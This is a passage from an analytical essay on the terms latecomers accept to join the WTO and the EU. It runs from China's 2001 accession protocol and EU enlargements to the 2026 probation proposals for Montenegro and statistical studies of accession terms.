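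Section 16 made it easier to restrict surges of Chinese goods. The ordinary WTO safeguard requires *serious injury* to domestic producers and normally applies to imports from every country. Under section 16, a member could act against China alone and only had to show *material injury* or the threat of it, which is a lower standard. If 60 days of talks with China produced no agreement, the member could limit the imports. China could retaliate only if the restriction lasted more than two years, or three if imports had risen in absolute terms. Other members could also restrict Chinese goods diverted to them by the first restriction. The United States used section 16 in 2009 to put extra tariffs on Chinese tyres, and China lost its challenge at the WTO.

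The yearly review in section 18 of the Protocol was mainly an American demand. Sixteen WTO committees and councils each examined China's record before the General Council did. In the first review, in 2002, China declined to give written answers to questions from the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada, arguing that the Protocol did not require them and that the work was overwhelming its staff. The review ended without any conclusion on whether China was complying.

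Section 11.3 of China's accession protocol requires the country to abolish export taxes, except on products listed in an annex and for certain fees that GATT rules allow. The GATT does not require its members to abolish export taxes.

Three of these provisions had end dates. The yearly reviews were to finish within ten years, and the special safeguard was to end after twelve years, in December 2013. The part of section 15 that let importers set aside Chinese prices was to expire after fifteen years, in December 2016. Section 11.3 and the special rules on subsidies have no end date.

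### How the terms held up in disputes

Other members can enforce accession commitments through the WTO's dispute system. Slides from a WTO (2019) seminar on accession rules list seven completed disputes involving China's terms. In the earliest attempt to enforce one of these terms, Canada, the EU and the United States complained about Chinese tariffs on car parts. China had agreed to charge no more than 10% on kits of parts if it ever created a separate tariff category for them. It was treating such kits as complete cars, which faced an average tariff of 25%. A panel found a breach, but the Appellate Body, which heard appeals at the time, reversed that finding because the panel had misunderstood the Chinese measure.

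China did worse over export taxes. The United States and the EU challenged them in two cases, with Mexico in Raw Materials and with Japan in Rare Earths. China wanted to defend its taxes under Article XX of the GATT, the *general exceptions*, which let a member depart from the rules for purposes such as protecting health or public morals.

China had reason to hope it could rely on exceptions to WTO rules, because in an earlier case about imported publications and films the Appellate Body had allowed it to argue public morals in defence of restrictions on who could import them. The relevant commitment began with the words "Without prejudice to China's right to regulate trade", and the Appellate Body read that right as including the use of exceptions.

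Section 11.3 has no such opening, so in Raw Materials the panel and then the Appellate Body concluded that China could not use the general exceptions to justify its export taxes. In Rare Earths, China argued instead that each accession commitment belongs to whichever WTO agreement it is most closely related to, that export taxes are a GATT matter, and that the GATT's exceptions must therefore apply. The panel majority disagreed, partly because the GATT contains no duty to abolish export taxes that section 11.3 could be attached to. One panelist dissented, reasoning that section 11.3 enlarged China's duties under the GATT and that the GATT's exceptions therefore applied.

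The Appellate Body later took a more flexible approach, in which the answer depends on whether there is an "objective link" between the accession commitment and existing WTO duties, not just on whether the commitment explicitly refers to the GATT. China still could not justify its export taxes. It may not tax exports of rare earths even to protect health, while most WTO members may do so without giving any reason.

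The dissent's reading of how the agreements fit together seems more natural to me, but the majority's reading has a practical lesson for applicants. The outcome depended on a few words that China had obtained in one section and not in another. Years earlier, when writing about the investment terms, Qin had warned that the Protocol left unclear how China's special rules related to the GATT's exceptions, and that judges would have to fill the gap. The same problem arose here.

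The dispute over section 15 ended without a ruling. One subparagraph expired in December 2016, on the date China had negotiated, and China maintained that importing countries now had to use Chinese prices as they would any other member's. The EU and the United States disagreed, arguing that the rest of section 15 remained in force. China brought cases against both. In February 2019 a panel was hearing the case against the EU (DS516), while the case against the United States had not got beyond consultations. Later that year China asked the panel to suspend its work, and in 2020 the panel's authority lapsed because the suspension had lasted twelve months.

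### Who wanted these terms

Many Chinese officials described the Protocol as part of China's own reforms rather than as a list of concessions extracted by existing members. Beijing Review's *China's WTO Entry* reports that the trade minister, Shi Guangsheng, said joining reflected the government's determination to deepen reform. Qin, who is critical of the terms, wrote that China accepted them "apparently for its own policy reasons". On this view, reformers in Beijing wanted outside commitments for much the same reason that Salinas wanted NAFTA.

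Ministers have good reason to present a hard bargain as their own idea, so Shi's statement proves little. China had also carried out two decades of market reforms without any WTO obligation to do so. The terms themselves are better evidence, and the reform explanation fits much of the Protocol but not the terms that hurt Chinese exporters most. A reformer could want court appeals, published laws and an end to government interference in state firms. It is hard to see what a reformer gained from section 16, which let other countries block Chinese exports that broke no rule. Section 15 gave China some incentive to free its markets, since an importer that recognised China as a market economy had to stop using the special method, but the importer's own law set the test for recognition.

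American officials came to think they had got too little from China's accession. In USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Robert B. Zoellick Welcomes Developments on China's WTO Accession* (2001), Zoellick described China's promise to open its markets as a firm commitment. In its first yearly report on compliance, in December 2002, the office found significant progress and some major problems, including late translations. By January 2018 it was telling Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry on terms that had failed to produce an open, market-oriented trade policy.

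The terms could have been both harsh and ineffective. Anyone can check whether China taxes exports of a particular metal, but it is much harder to prove that officials influenced a state firm's choice of supplier "directly or indirectly", as the Protocol puts it. Incumbents who set many demanding terms may be able to enforce only those whose violation leaves written evidence.

Qin found no passage in the Protocol or the working party's report that explains why China needed special rules. She inferred that the reason was China's size, because the major trading powers feared its producers and wanted access to its market. China was then the sixth-largest trading nation. Her explanation fits the bargaining formula, where *g* is the gain from new customers minus the loss from new competitors. Taiwan finished its talks at almost the same time as China but signed the standard protocol, so lateness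 alone cannot explain China's terms.

A signed text also does not show what either side would have settled for, which negotiators had good reason to keep to themselves. In April 1999 Zhu brought a far-reaching offer to Washington. President Bill Clinton turned it down, and the two governments signed an agreement seven months later. Clinton evidently thought that he could do better or that Congress would reject the April offer, but neither that offer nor the final treaty shows the worst deal China would have taken. Perhaps China would have accepted a safeguard lasting twenty years, or perhaps the Americans would have dropped the safeguard altogether if China had held out for another year.

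### China as an incumbent

Membership allowed China to influence new rules. Williams reported that China backed the developing countries on the day ministers approved its entry. At the same meeting, in Doha, ministers launched a new round of trade talks. China took part when a small group of ministers tried to settle that round's main terms in July 2008. The attempt failed, largely because the United States could not agree with India and China on how far developing countries could raise farm tariffs when imports surged.

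That was considerable influence for a member that had joined less than seven years earlier, but it was mostly the power to refuse. China did not use it to remove its own entry terms. The safeguard and the yearly reviews ended on the dates in the Protocol, and the ban on export taxes remains. China also could not easily use its terms to raise the standard for others. The working party's report records that members regarded the commitments as "solely those of China", with no effect on their own duties or on later negotiations.

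*Special and differential treatment* gives developing countries longer deadlines and lighter duties. In 2001 members resisted giving China all of it, citing the size and growth of its economy. In September 2025 the prime minister, Li Qiang, said that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. The pledge was voluntary, and China kept its status as a developing country and the treatment it already had.

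China also funds a programme that supports poor countries during and after their accession talks. Zawya's *China Round Table looks at benefits of World Trade Organization (WTO) accession* describes the programme's fourteenth round table, which China co-hosted in March 2026.

### Applicants since 2001

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, finished its talks in 2001 and could have joined at the same time as China. Its government suspended the bid before ministers could approve it, and Vanuatu did not join until 2012. It probably lost less by staying out than China would have, because it already had preferential access to several rich markets as one of the *least developed countries*, a United Nations category for the poorest states. Chan's model predicts that an outsider in this position will concede less.

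In 2002 the WTO's members adopted softer guidelines for admitting least developed countries, which ask incumbents to show restraint in their demands. They strengthened the guidelines in 2012, setting benchmarks for tariffs. Applicants still seem to face pressure to offer more. In March 2025 Ethiopia, one of these countries, offered to cap its farm tariffs below the benchmark, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Ethiopia Aims to Conclude WTO Accession Talks by March 2026* (2025). A lower cap is a bigger concession because it leaves the government less room to protect its farmers.

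Later applicants' terms do look lighter than China's by number of commitments. China accepted 143 binding paragraphs from its working party report. Afghanistan, which joined in 2016, accepted 37, and the draft report for Ethiopia contained 32 specific commitment provisions in April 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Reaffirms Readiness As WTO Accession Talks Enter Seventh Round in Geneva* (2026). But paragraphs differ in weight, and in one of its 37, Afghanistan gave up all export subsidies for farm products.

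Only Comoros and Timor-Leste joined the WTO between early 2018 and March 2026, both in 2024. Their entry brought the total to 166 members, 38 of which had joined since 1995. Ethiopia and Uzbekistan, the two most advanced applicants, hoped to join at the ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, but neither did.

Ethiopia began its bid in 2003. At first 22 countries demanded access to its market, and four later withdrew their requests, according to Addis Fortune's *Ethiopia's WTO accession enters final stretch after two decades drift*. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia's WTO Bid Has 6 Trade Deals Left* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Ethiopia had signed 11 of 17 bilateral deals and its working party had set no date for another meeting. By then the government had reviewed more than 460 legal instruments. Its trade minister asked members to be flexible, but she also called membership an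 "international, legally binding anchor" against the reversal of reforms. Like China's reformers, she seems to want some of the obligations for their own sake, which weakens her bargaining position when she asks for fewer of them.

Uzbekistan's working party dates from December 1994, before the WTO opened. The European Union prepared its position in case ministers admitted the country in March 2026. By then Uzbekistan had made many of its changes. In 2025 alone it brought 68 legislative acts into line with international requirements, lifted export restrictions and abolished compulsory certification for 747 categories of product (Ismailov, 2026, *Uzbekistan advances global trade ties with successful WTO talks*). These reforms may be good for Uzbekistan whether or not it joins. But an applicant that changes its laws before it is admitted has fewer concessions left to offer the last members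 whose agreement it needs.

By the end of 2025 Uzbekistan had completed 33 bilateral agreements and only its talks with Taiwan were still open, according to UzA's *Uzbekistan reaches final stage of WTO accession negotiations*. Taiwan was itself an applicant until its talks ended in September 2001, and as a member it now has a say over Uzbekistan's terms. In August 2026 the working party's chair said that substantial work remained, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan advances WTO membership talks, targets 2026 accession* (2026). In November, Trend's *Uzbekistan seeks to accelerate WTO accession negotiations* (2026) reported that officials were preparing for a fourteenth meeting to cover unfinished bilateral talks and the wording of Uzbekistan's final commitments.

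## What new members accepted to enter the European Union

Uzbekistan has changed dozens of laws to join the WTO, but it can still bargain over its tariffs and the wording of its commitments. A candidate for the EU has to change far more of its law and has much less room to bargain. The six founders set this principle when the first enlargement talks opened, and on the same day they added to the law that applicants would have to accept.

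### Fishing rights in the first enlargement

France had kept Britain out for most of the 1960s. After President Charles de Gaulle resigned, the six founders agreed to open talks, and on 30 June 1970 they met Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway in Luxembourg. Allers recounts in *Attacking the Sacred Cow* that the six insisted on the applicants accepting the entire acquis, the Community's existing body of law.

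That same day, the founders' agriculture ministers agreed the outline of a common fisheries policy that would let boats from any member state fish in the waters of any other, right up to the beaches. In October the ministers settled the main regulations, and British diplomats reported from Brussels that nobody at the meeting had mentioned the papers the applicants had sent. The regulations were to take effect on 1 February 1971, almost two years before any applicant could vote.

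The common fisheries policy suited the six founders much better than the applicants. It let members fish in one another's waters, and the six agreed on it just as the applicants, who had the richest waters, were seeking to join. The six imported more fish than they exported, while Britain and Norway exported more than they imported, according to a speaker in a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1971). In July 1970 Britain asked the six to delay the policy until the applicants could take part in discussing it, but they went ahead.

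The applicants had missed an earlier chance to act together. In March 1970 the MP Jo Grimond asked the British government to invite Norway, Denmark and Ireland to a conference on fish stocks and fishing limits. The minister replied that the talks would serve no useful purpose, because international commissions already dealt with conservation and the Community had not yet agreed a fisheries policy (Hansard, 1970). A joint position might have helped the four applicants, but as outsiders they still could not have voted against the regulations.

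The applicants did win exceptions on fishing. The accession treaty let member states reserve the waters within six miles of their coasts for local boats until the end of 1982, and the waters within twelve miles along certain stretches. According to CVCE, a documentation centre on European integration, these stretches included the north and west coasts of Ireland, the Norwegian coast from the Soviet frontier to Egersund, and the coasts of five French departments. France, a founding member, therefore used the applicants' exception to protect its own inshore boats.

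Ireland was in a weak position throughout its entry talks. Fisheries dominated them, according to Geary in *Ireland's EEC Enlargement Negotiations and the Common Fisheries Policy, 1970-1972*. But the Irish government wanted to join on almost any terms, so it had little choice but to accept a policy that would hurt its fishermen.

British fishermen cared less about the terms at first than they did later. Fishing News' *1973 was a momentous year for the British fishing industry* reports that the six-mile limit calmed most fears, and that the newspaper's first issue after Britain joined covered entry in a single paragraph. In 1977 the member states extended their fishing limits to 200 miles, so the principle of equal access covered a far larger area, including some of the richest fishing grounds in Europe. Nobody could have known the value of Britain's concession when it signed.

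The latecomers had votes by the time the members agreed on a full fisheries policy in January 1983. The policy extended the coastal limits for another ten years, let states widen them to twelve miles, and divided the catch into national quotas. It kept equal access beyond the coastal waters.

### A budget designed for six

In April 1970, ten weeks before the membership talks opened, the founders settled how to pay for the Community. It would receive customs duties, levies on imported food and a share of value added tax, up to 1% of a standard tax base. It spent most of its money supporting farm prices. Britain bought much of its food from outside the Community and had a small farm sector, so it paid in a lot and got little back.

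A Labour government renegotiated Britain's terms in 1974 and 1975 and won a referendum on the result, but the refund formula it obtained produced no refunds in its first years. In May 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government, elected the year before, got the other members to cut Britain's net contribution for 1980 and 1981 by two thirds, as CVCE records, and to promise some reduction for 1982. At Fontainebleau in June 1984 they agreed on a lasting rebate, under which Britain would receive 1,000 million ecu for 1984 and, in later years, 66% of the gap between its VAT payments and what it received from the Community budget. If it paid 3 billion in VAT and received 1.5 billion, for example, it would get back about 1 billion. Germany would pay only two thirds of its normal share of the cost, according to the text that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation reproduces.

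Britain won its budget rebate in 1984 because the Community was running out of money. Farm surpluses had pushed spending close to the limit of the Community's income, and the other governments wanted to raise the VAT ceiling from 1% to 1.4%. Every government had to agree to the increase and every national parliament had to ratify it. Britain consented in return for the rebate. Thatcher said the settlement was durable because it was linked to the VAT ceiling, so only a unanimous decision could change it (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1984).

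The rebate lasted until Britain left the EU in 2020, but it corrected the problem only for Britain. The Community kept collecting the same kinds of revenue and spending most of it on farming. Britain got the rebate eleven years after joining, even though it had the same standing in the institutions as France, Germany and Italy. A latecomer with a similar grievance but no way to hold up a decision would probably have waited longer.

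### The Copenhagen criteria and the negotiating chapters

The treaty under which Britain applied asked only that an applicant be a European state. In June 1993, with many post-communist countries hoping to join, EU leaders meeting in Copenhagen set three criteria for candidates:

1. stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities;
2. a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU;
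3. the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the aims of political, economic and monetary union.

The leaders added that the EU must be able to absorb new members, a condition no candidate can meet by its own efforts.

Some of these demands went beyond what the existing members owed one another. Community law contained no general duty to protect minorities, and France has never signed the Council of Europe's main convention on the subject. Denmark and Britain had just negotiated the right to stay out of the single currency, while every later entrant has had to commit to adopting the euro eventually. These extra demands resemble the WTO-plus commitments in the China Protocol, although there are far fewer of them. The demand to protect minorities later became a rule for all members. When the members redrafted the EU's founding values, Hungary, which was about to join,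 pressed for a reference to the rights of people belonging to minorities, and Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union has included it since 2009.

Negotiators divide the acquis into chapters on subjects such as competition, fisheries and the judiciary. There were 31 for the countries that joined in 2004 and there are now 35, most of them grouped into six clusters. The Commission first goes through each chapter with the candidate to find where its laws differ from the EU's. The member states open the chapter once the candidate has met any opening conditions. The candidate then makes its reforms, and when the member states are satisfied they close the chapter provisionally and can reopen it until the whole treaty is ready. The member states must agree unanimously to open or close a chapter, so a candidate that takes the chapters one by one gives each existing member more than sixty chances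 to block it.

Accession talks are mostly about timing. Each rule in the acquis, the EU's existing body of law, is a bargain among the current members. If they rewrote a rule for one applicant, every member that lost out in the original bargain would have a reason to reopen it. They instead negotiate temporary transition periods, after which the original bargain is unchanged for the other members. These periods set how long the applicant may take to apply a rule, and sometimes how long existing members may delay extending its benefits.

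New members obtained a few permanent exceptions. Sweden, which joined in 1995, may go on selling snus, a moist oral tobacco that the EU bans elsewhere. Finland and Sweden got a new category of regional aid for thinly populated areas. Malta, which joined in 2004, may permanently restrict purchases of second homes. Existing members gave up little by granting these three exceptions, so the exceptions are weak evidence of what an applicant could get on a subject those members cared about.

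### The terms of 2004

Ten states joined the EU on 1 May 2004. Eight were post-communist countries, of which Poland was by far the largest, and the others were Cyprus and Malta. Two of their terms show how existing members used transition periods to protect themselves.

The first concerned farm payments. The EU began paying farmers directly in 1992 to compensate them for cuts in guaranteed prices. The existing members argued at first that farmers in the new member states needed no compensation because they had never received those prices. They eventually offered 25% of the existing members' level in 2004, 30% in 2005, 35% in 2006 and 40% in 2007, rising by ten percentage points a year to 100% in 2013.

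A farm in a new member state that qualified for €10,000 a year at the full rate of EU direct payments would have received €2,500 in 2004, and €58,000 instead of €100,000 over the ten years to 2013. Governments could top up the payments by up to 30 percentage points, but mainly from their own budgets, so taxpayers in poorer countries carried some of the cost. The farm still had to compete in the single market from the first day. In October 2002, two months before the talks ended, the existing members agreed a ceiling on farm spending that lasted until 2013, and the ten states about to join had no vote on it.

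The second term, known as the 2+3+2 formula, restricted the free movement of workers from the eight post-communist entrants. For the first two years, each old member could apply its own national rules to these workers. It could continue for three more years if it notified the Commission, and for a final two only if its labour market faced serious disturbance or the threat of it. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets at once, while Germany and Austria kept restrictions for the full seven years, until the end of April 2011. A Polish electrician therefore had the duties of EU membership for seven years before gaining one of its basic rights, the freedom to take an ordinary job in Berlin.

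The new members obtained delays too. Poland, for instance, could restrict foreigners' purchases of farmland for twelve years, and several countries got extra time to build sewage plants to EU standards. These helped, but existing members delayed full farm payments and the free movement of workers, the two benefits that many of the new members' citizens wanted most.

### Two explanations of the terms

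*National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* (Moravcsik and Vachudova, 2003) explains these terms by *asymmetric interdependence*. When one of two interdependent economies needs the other much more, it has more to gain from an agreement and concedes more to get it. The ten entrants' combined output was about 5% of the EU's, and most of them sold more than half their exports to the EU. Membership was worth a great deal to each of them, while the incumbents gained little from any single entry. Even a poor offer was better for an applicant than staying out while its neighbours joined.

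This explains well who made the concessions, but it explains less well whether an applicant will keep its promises, or why applicants in much the same economic position behaved so differently. Slovakia, the usual example, depended on the EU market as much as its neighbours did. But its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, harassed the opposition and ignored the constitutional court, and in 1997 the Commission found that Slovakia failed the political criteria. Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election. The next government moved quickly, and Slovakia joined with the others in 2004.

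Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, tried to explain differences of this kind. In their *external incentives model*, a government adopts an EU rule if the reward is greater than the domestic cost of adopting it. They expected compliance to depend on four things:

- how clearly the EU states the condition;
- how large the reward is and how soon it comes;
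- whether the government believes both the promise to admit it if it complies and the threat to exclude it if it does not;
- how much the rule would cost the government, and how many groups at home could block it.

The third condition can fail in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a governing party values membership at 20 and the loss from a court reform at 6. It thinks the country has a 70% chance of admission with the reform and a 10% chance without it. The reform adds 60 percentage points, worth 12, so the party goes ahead. Now suppose the party thinks the EU wants the country for strategic reasons and has a 60% chance of admitting it even without the reform. The reform then adds only ten points, worth 2, and the party leaves the courts as they are. It does the same if it expects a member state to veto the country's admission regardless of reform.

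The model fits Mečiar, who could have lost office if elections had been fair and courts independent. It also fits Turkey, whose reforms slowed after several governments made clear that they did not want it as a member. North Macedonia is a less clear case. It changed its name in 2019 to end a dispute with Greece, but France and then Bulgaria blocked the opening of talks. Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026) notes that the country has still not added Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution, which is now a condition for going further. Its politicians may be reluctant because they no longer believe the promise of membership or because the amendment is unpopular, and the model is consistent with either explanation.

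The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Asymmetric interdependence explains why the entrants accepted reduced farm payments, which required no reform from them. External incentives explain why some governments rewrote their laws on time and others did not. The external incentives model also predicts that the prospect of membership stops motivating reform after entry, because a country stays a member whether or not it respects the conditions. In the example, reform then adds nothing to the chance of membership, so the party has no reason to accept a loss of 6 to keep its courts independent.

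### What new members did with their votes

Several countries that joined the EU late have shaped new rules and new spending despite the terms they accepted on entry, usually when the older members needed their consent.

Greece joined in 1981 and threatened to block the entry of Spain and Portugal until the Community agreed in 1985 to a special aid programme for its Mediterranean regions. Spain, which joined in 1986, used the same method on a larger scale. During the Maastricht Treaty negotiations in 1991, its prime minister, Felipe González, refused to accept monetary union without more money for poorer members. The treaty created a Cohesion Fund for states with income per head below 90% of the average. The fund had about 15 billion ecu for its first seven years, and the rules reserved between 52% and 58% of that for Spain.

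Spain also protected its gains from later entrants. In the negotiations on the Treaty of Nice in 2000, Spain kept its veto over regional spending until the members had settled the budget due to start in 2007, by which time ten mostly poorer states would have joined. A state that once complained about the incumbents' terms can therefore defend its own position after it joins.

Other latecomers influenced policies unrelated to their own entry terms. A British commissioner, Lord Cockfield, drew up the programme of nearly 300 measures that created the single market. Four years after joining, Poland worked with Sweden to propose the Eastern Partnership, which brought Ukraine and Moldova closer to the EU. New members must accept the acquis as it stands on the day they join, but they can influence what the EU does afterwards.

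After joining, Hungary and Poland weakened the independence of their courts, which the older members had not expected. After his party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, wrote a new constitution, cut back the powers of the constitutional court and forced many senior judges into early retirement. From 2015 Poland's Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional court and of judicial appointments. A candidate that did these things would have risked being refused accession talks, as Slovakia was in 1997, but the EU has no power to expel a member.

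Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the other members to suspend a state's voting rights, but only after all their governments agree that it has committed a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values. The Commission began the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. The two governments promised to protect each other, and neither lost its voting rights.

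The EU had more effect once it could withhold money. In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's regional funding, and the Commission held back pandemic recovery money from both Hungary and Poland. Poland received its money after voters replaced the government in 2023. Hungary changed some laws on its courts, and in December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion, the day before a summit where Orbán was threatening to veto the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied that the two were connected. In both countries, elections did more than financial pressure to change the government's course, although the loss of money may have influenced voters.

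The EU's leverage weakened after entry but did not disappear. The Union could still withhold payments and, for Romania and Bulgaria, full membership of the passport-free Schengen area. Both countries joined in 2007 under a special system for monitoring their courts. Mediafax's *Zece ani de probă* reports that the Commission formally ended this system only in September 2023.

### The four candidates closest to joining

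No state has joined since Croatia in 2013, but talks have sped up, largely because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In autumn 2026 the Commission published its annual reports on the candidates, with plans for the four most advanced.

| Country | Progress at the time of the reports | When talks could end |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | All 33 main chapters open, 21 provisionally closed | December 2026 |
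| Albania | All clusters open, four chapters provisionally closed | End of 2027 |
| Moldova | Four of six clusters open | Early 2028 |
| Ukraine | Four of six clusters open | End of 2028 |

These are targets. Babel reports that the Commission considers Moldova's target ambitious and wants Ukraine to reform faster, especially its courts. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* reports that both countries have met the conditions for opening their remaining negotiating clusters.

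Montenegro closed two more chapters of its accession talks on 6 November, on free movement of goods and on food safety, according to the European Commission's *Enlargement* (2026). That brought the number of closed chapters to 23. In October the Council had approved conclusions on the financial package for Montenegro's accession, according to The New Union Post's *Montenegro edges closer to EU accession, 3 chapters at once* (2026). If the talks end on time, the governments could sign a treaty in June 2027, and Montenegro hopes to join in 2028. Every member state and Montenegro would have to ratify the treaty first. The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026) describes December as decisive for all four candidates.

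Ukraine's accession talks show that a member state can keep using its veto as leverage after a change of government. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary blocked the talks for 17 months. Its successor lifted the veto in June 2026 but within weeks threatened to restore it unless Ukraine carried out an agreement on the rights of its Hungarian minority. On 12 October Ukraine's parliament passed a law on education in minority languages, and the next day the EU opened two more negotiating clusters. Hungary thus obtained in a few months a concession it could hardly have won from Ukraine by itself.

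### Proposals to limit new members' votes

The older members' experience with Orbán has changed what they ask of the next entrants. In 2025 politicians and officials discussed admitting states without a full veto until the EU had reformed its voting rules. In 2026 the Commission proposed to governments a *reverse membership* model, in which a country would join first and integrate fully later. Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, said member states had not supported it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Commissioner Kos*.

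On 6 October 2026 Kos presented a different package. By early December its parts and the two earlier ideas stood at different stages.

| Idea | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Admit new members with no veto at first | Dropped |
| Reverse membership | Rejected by member states |
| Decide intermediate steps in accession talks by majority, keeping unanimity for final admission | Commission proposal, under discussion |
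| Let candidates join parts of EU policy before entry | Commission proposal, talks planned for early 2027 |
| Let the EU suspend a new member's vote during a probation period | Ambassadors broadly agree, treaty text unsettled |
| Limit farm support and market access for some Ukrainian products | Commission proposal, terms still open |

The proposals on majority voting and early integration would help candidates. If a majority could open and close chapters, one government would find it harder to do what Hungary did in 2026, though it could still block the final treaty. Early integration would cover energy, transport, artificial intelligence, security and defence. Interfax-Ukraine's *EU candidate countries could integrate into bloc structures before accession* (2026) reports that Kos presented it as support for the accession process rather than a replacement. But the EU could withdraw it if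 a country stopped meeting the conditions, according to Babel's *Єврокомісія ухвалила пакет змін до правил*. As in Chan's model, a candidate that already had some of the benefits should also concede less.

Ukraine's farm terms could be harsher than those of 2004. The same Babel report describes "targeted arrangements" that would considerably limit subsidies and access to the EU market for sensitive products. In 2004 Polish farmers received reduced payments but could sell freely. Kos has said that Ukraine will be a full part of the common farm policy and that the terms are still to be discussed, according to Eunews' *Four new countries; the EU needs to rethink its approach* (2026). She explained that Ukraine's farms are very large and productive and must not harm farmers in the EU. Ukraine is a large entrant whose firms compete with those of existing members, and the bargaining formula predicts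 a bigger concession in such cases.

The most important change concerns votes. Montenegro has about 600,000 people, so it would count for very little in decisions that take population into account. Its influence would come mainly from its veto on matters that need unanimity, such as sanctions, tax and further enlargement. Under the Commission's proposal, for fifteen years after entry the EU could take measures against a new member that seriously breached its values or the principle of *sincere cooperation*, which obliges member states to help the EU carry out its tasks. In the worst cases it could suspend the member's vote in the Council. Older members would remain subject only to Article 7, which requires near-unanimity. This is the EU's version of a WTO-plus commitment, and it both adds to the entrant's obligations and reduces its say.

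A new member would start with a full vote, and Kos says that there will be no two-tier membership and that new members will have equal rights, according to European Pravda's *Кос назвала пʼять кроків, які Єврокомісія пропонує для майбутніх членів ЄС* (2026). But if Hungary and Montenegro both dismantled their courts in 2030, the other members could suspend Montenegro's vote much more easily than Hungary's.

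How easily a new member's vote could be suspended depends on the voting rule. The Commission wants its proposal to suspend a vote to take effect unless a qualified majority of governments opposes it, meaning at least 55% of the states with 65% of the population. Ireland, which chairs the Council, suggested requiring a qualified majority in favour. Some governments want unanimity, according to Calea Europeană's *Președinția irlandeză a Consiliului UE propune reducerea la zece ani*. Montenegro's likeliest defenders are the seven "Friends of the Western Balkans", Austria, Italy, Croatia, Czechia, Greece, Slovakia and Slovenia, which have about 22% of the EU's population. Under unanimity, any one of them could block a suspension. Under Ireland's rule, they would need allies with about another 13% of the population. Under the Commission's, they would need at least eight more states with about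 another 43%.

The same group has had some success on the length of probation. Italy and others argued that fifteen years could hardly count as temporary, while the Netherlands and France pressed for strong guarantees on the rule of law. In mid-November the ambassadors broadly backed ten years as a basis for Montenegro's treaty, according to Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026), and Ireland's compromise would allow a five-year extension. A week later the Commission circulated a first draft of the relevant chapter, which kept the ten years but returned to the Commission's own voting rule. Germany, France and the Netherlands also want monitoring to continue after entry.

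Montenegro has no formal part in this discussion and, unlike on other chapters, its government cannot submit a negotiating position on the safeguards. Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026) calls them non-negotiable. According to Vesti.bg's *ЕС затяга правилата за новите членки*, an unnamed senior EU official told Euronews that such safeguards had always been somewhat one-sided. Croatia, Bulgaria and Romania also had to accept safeguard clauses, but those covered the economy, the single market and justice, and none threatened a member's vote.

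The timing weakens Montenegro's position further. It began talks in 2012 and has spent more than a decade rewriting its laws, and the new demand arrived about three months before the talks were due to end. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*, in which one side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the deal and the other side can then ask for more. The seventh grower would face the same problem if the six raised the joining fee after she had bought the new crates.

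Montenegro's leaders have been positive in public. The prime minister, Milojko Spajić, called the decision to drop the no-veto idea a success, according to Vesti.bg's *ЕС променя правилата за Черна гора*. Such statements are poor evidence of what they think, because Vesti.bg also reports that Montenegrin officials avoid open criticism for fear of endangering the talks. The opposition complains that Slovenia and Croatia never faced such terms. Montenegro cannot change the text, so its diplomats are asking friendly member states to add clear and objective criteria for suspending its vote.

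## Statistical studies of who gets which terms

Croatia joined the EU in 2013, four years before the Commission first moved to suspend a member's vote. Comparing it with Montenegro therefore cannot show whether Montenegro faces stricter terms because it is joining later or because of what Hungary and Poland did. Researchers try to separate such causes statistically by comparing many entrants at once. Most of their studies cover the GATT and the WTO, because the EU offers few cases. The EU has admitted 22 states since its foundation, in seven waves, and the states in each wave faced much the same terms.

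### Larger markets and longer talks

Pelc (2011), in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, compared how far 18 recent entrants had to open their markets, product by product, using six-digit customs codes, which separate roasted coffee from unroasted. He found that countries with more valuable markets had to open them further, after allowing for the tariff each country charged on a product before it joined and for many national characteristics.

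In ordinary trade talks, a large market gives a government leverage, because it can refuse to open that market until others open theirs. At accession, the incumbents make no new concessions. They have already settled their tariffs with one another, and the entrant gets those tariffs by joining. Pelc argued that the incumbents' exporters therefore drive the talks, and exporters push hardest where they could sell most.

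The bargaining formula did not predict this. Under the formula, an applicant that brings the incumbents more should concede less, or about the same if the incumbents can make a final offer. The formula is wrong because it treats a concession as a cash transfer, in which the entrant loses exactly what the incumbents gain. A tariff cut by a country of 200 million people is worth far more to foreign exporters than the same cut by a country of 2 million, so they ask the larger country for more cuts.

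Pelc also found that middle-income entrants got the hardest terms. Existing members demanded less of the poorest countries, and the richest had the most skilled negotiators. More democratic entrants opened their markets further overall but resisted more in key industries. These findings are less certain than the one about market size. The data cover many product lines but only eighteen countries, which makes it hard to establish that terms get harder and then easier as income rises.

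The most direct evidence on lateness comes from *The political economy of WTO accession* (Jones 2009), which found that as the number of completed WTO accessions grew, applicants took longer to get in, accepted more commitments on rules and had to cap their tariffs at lower levels. Jones suggested that members were learning from each accession how to ask for more from the next applicant.

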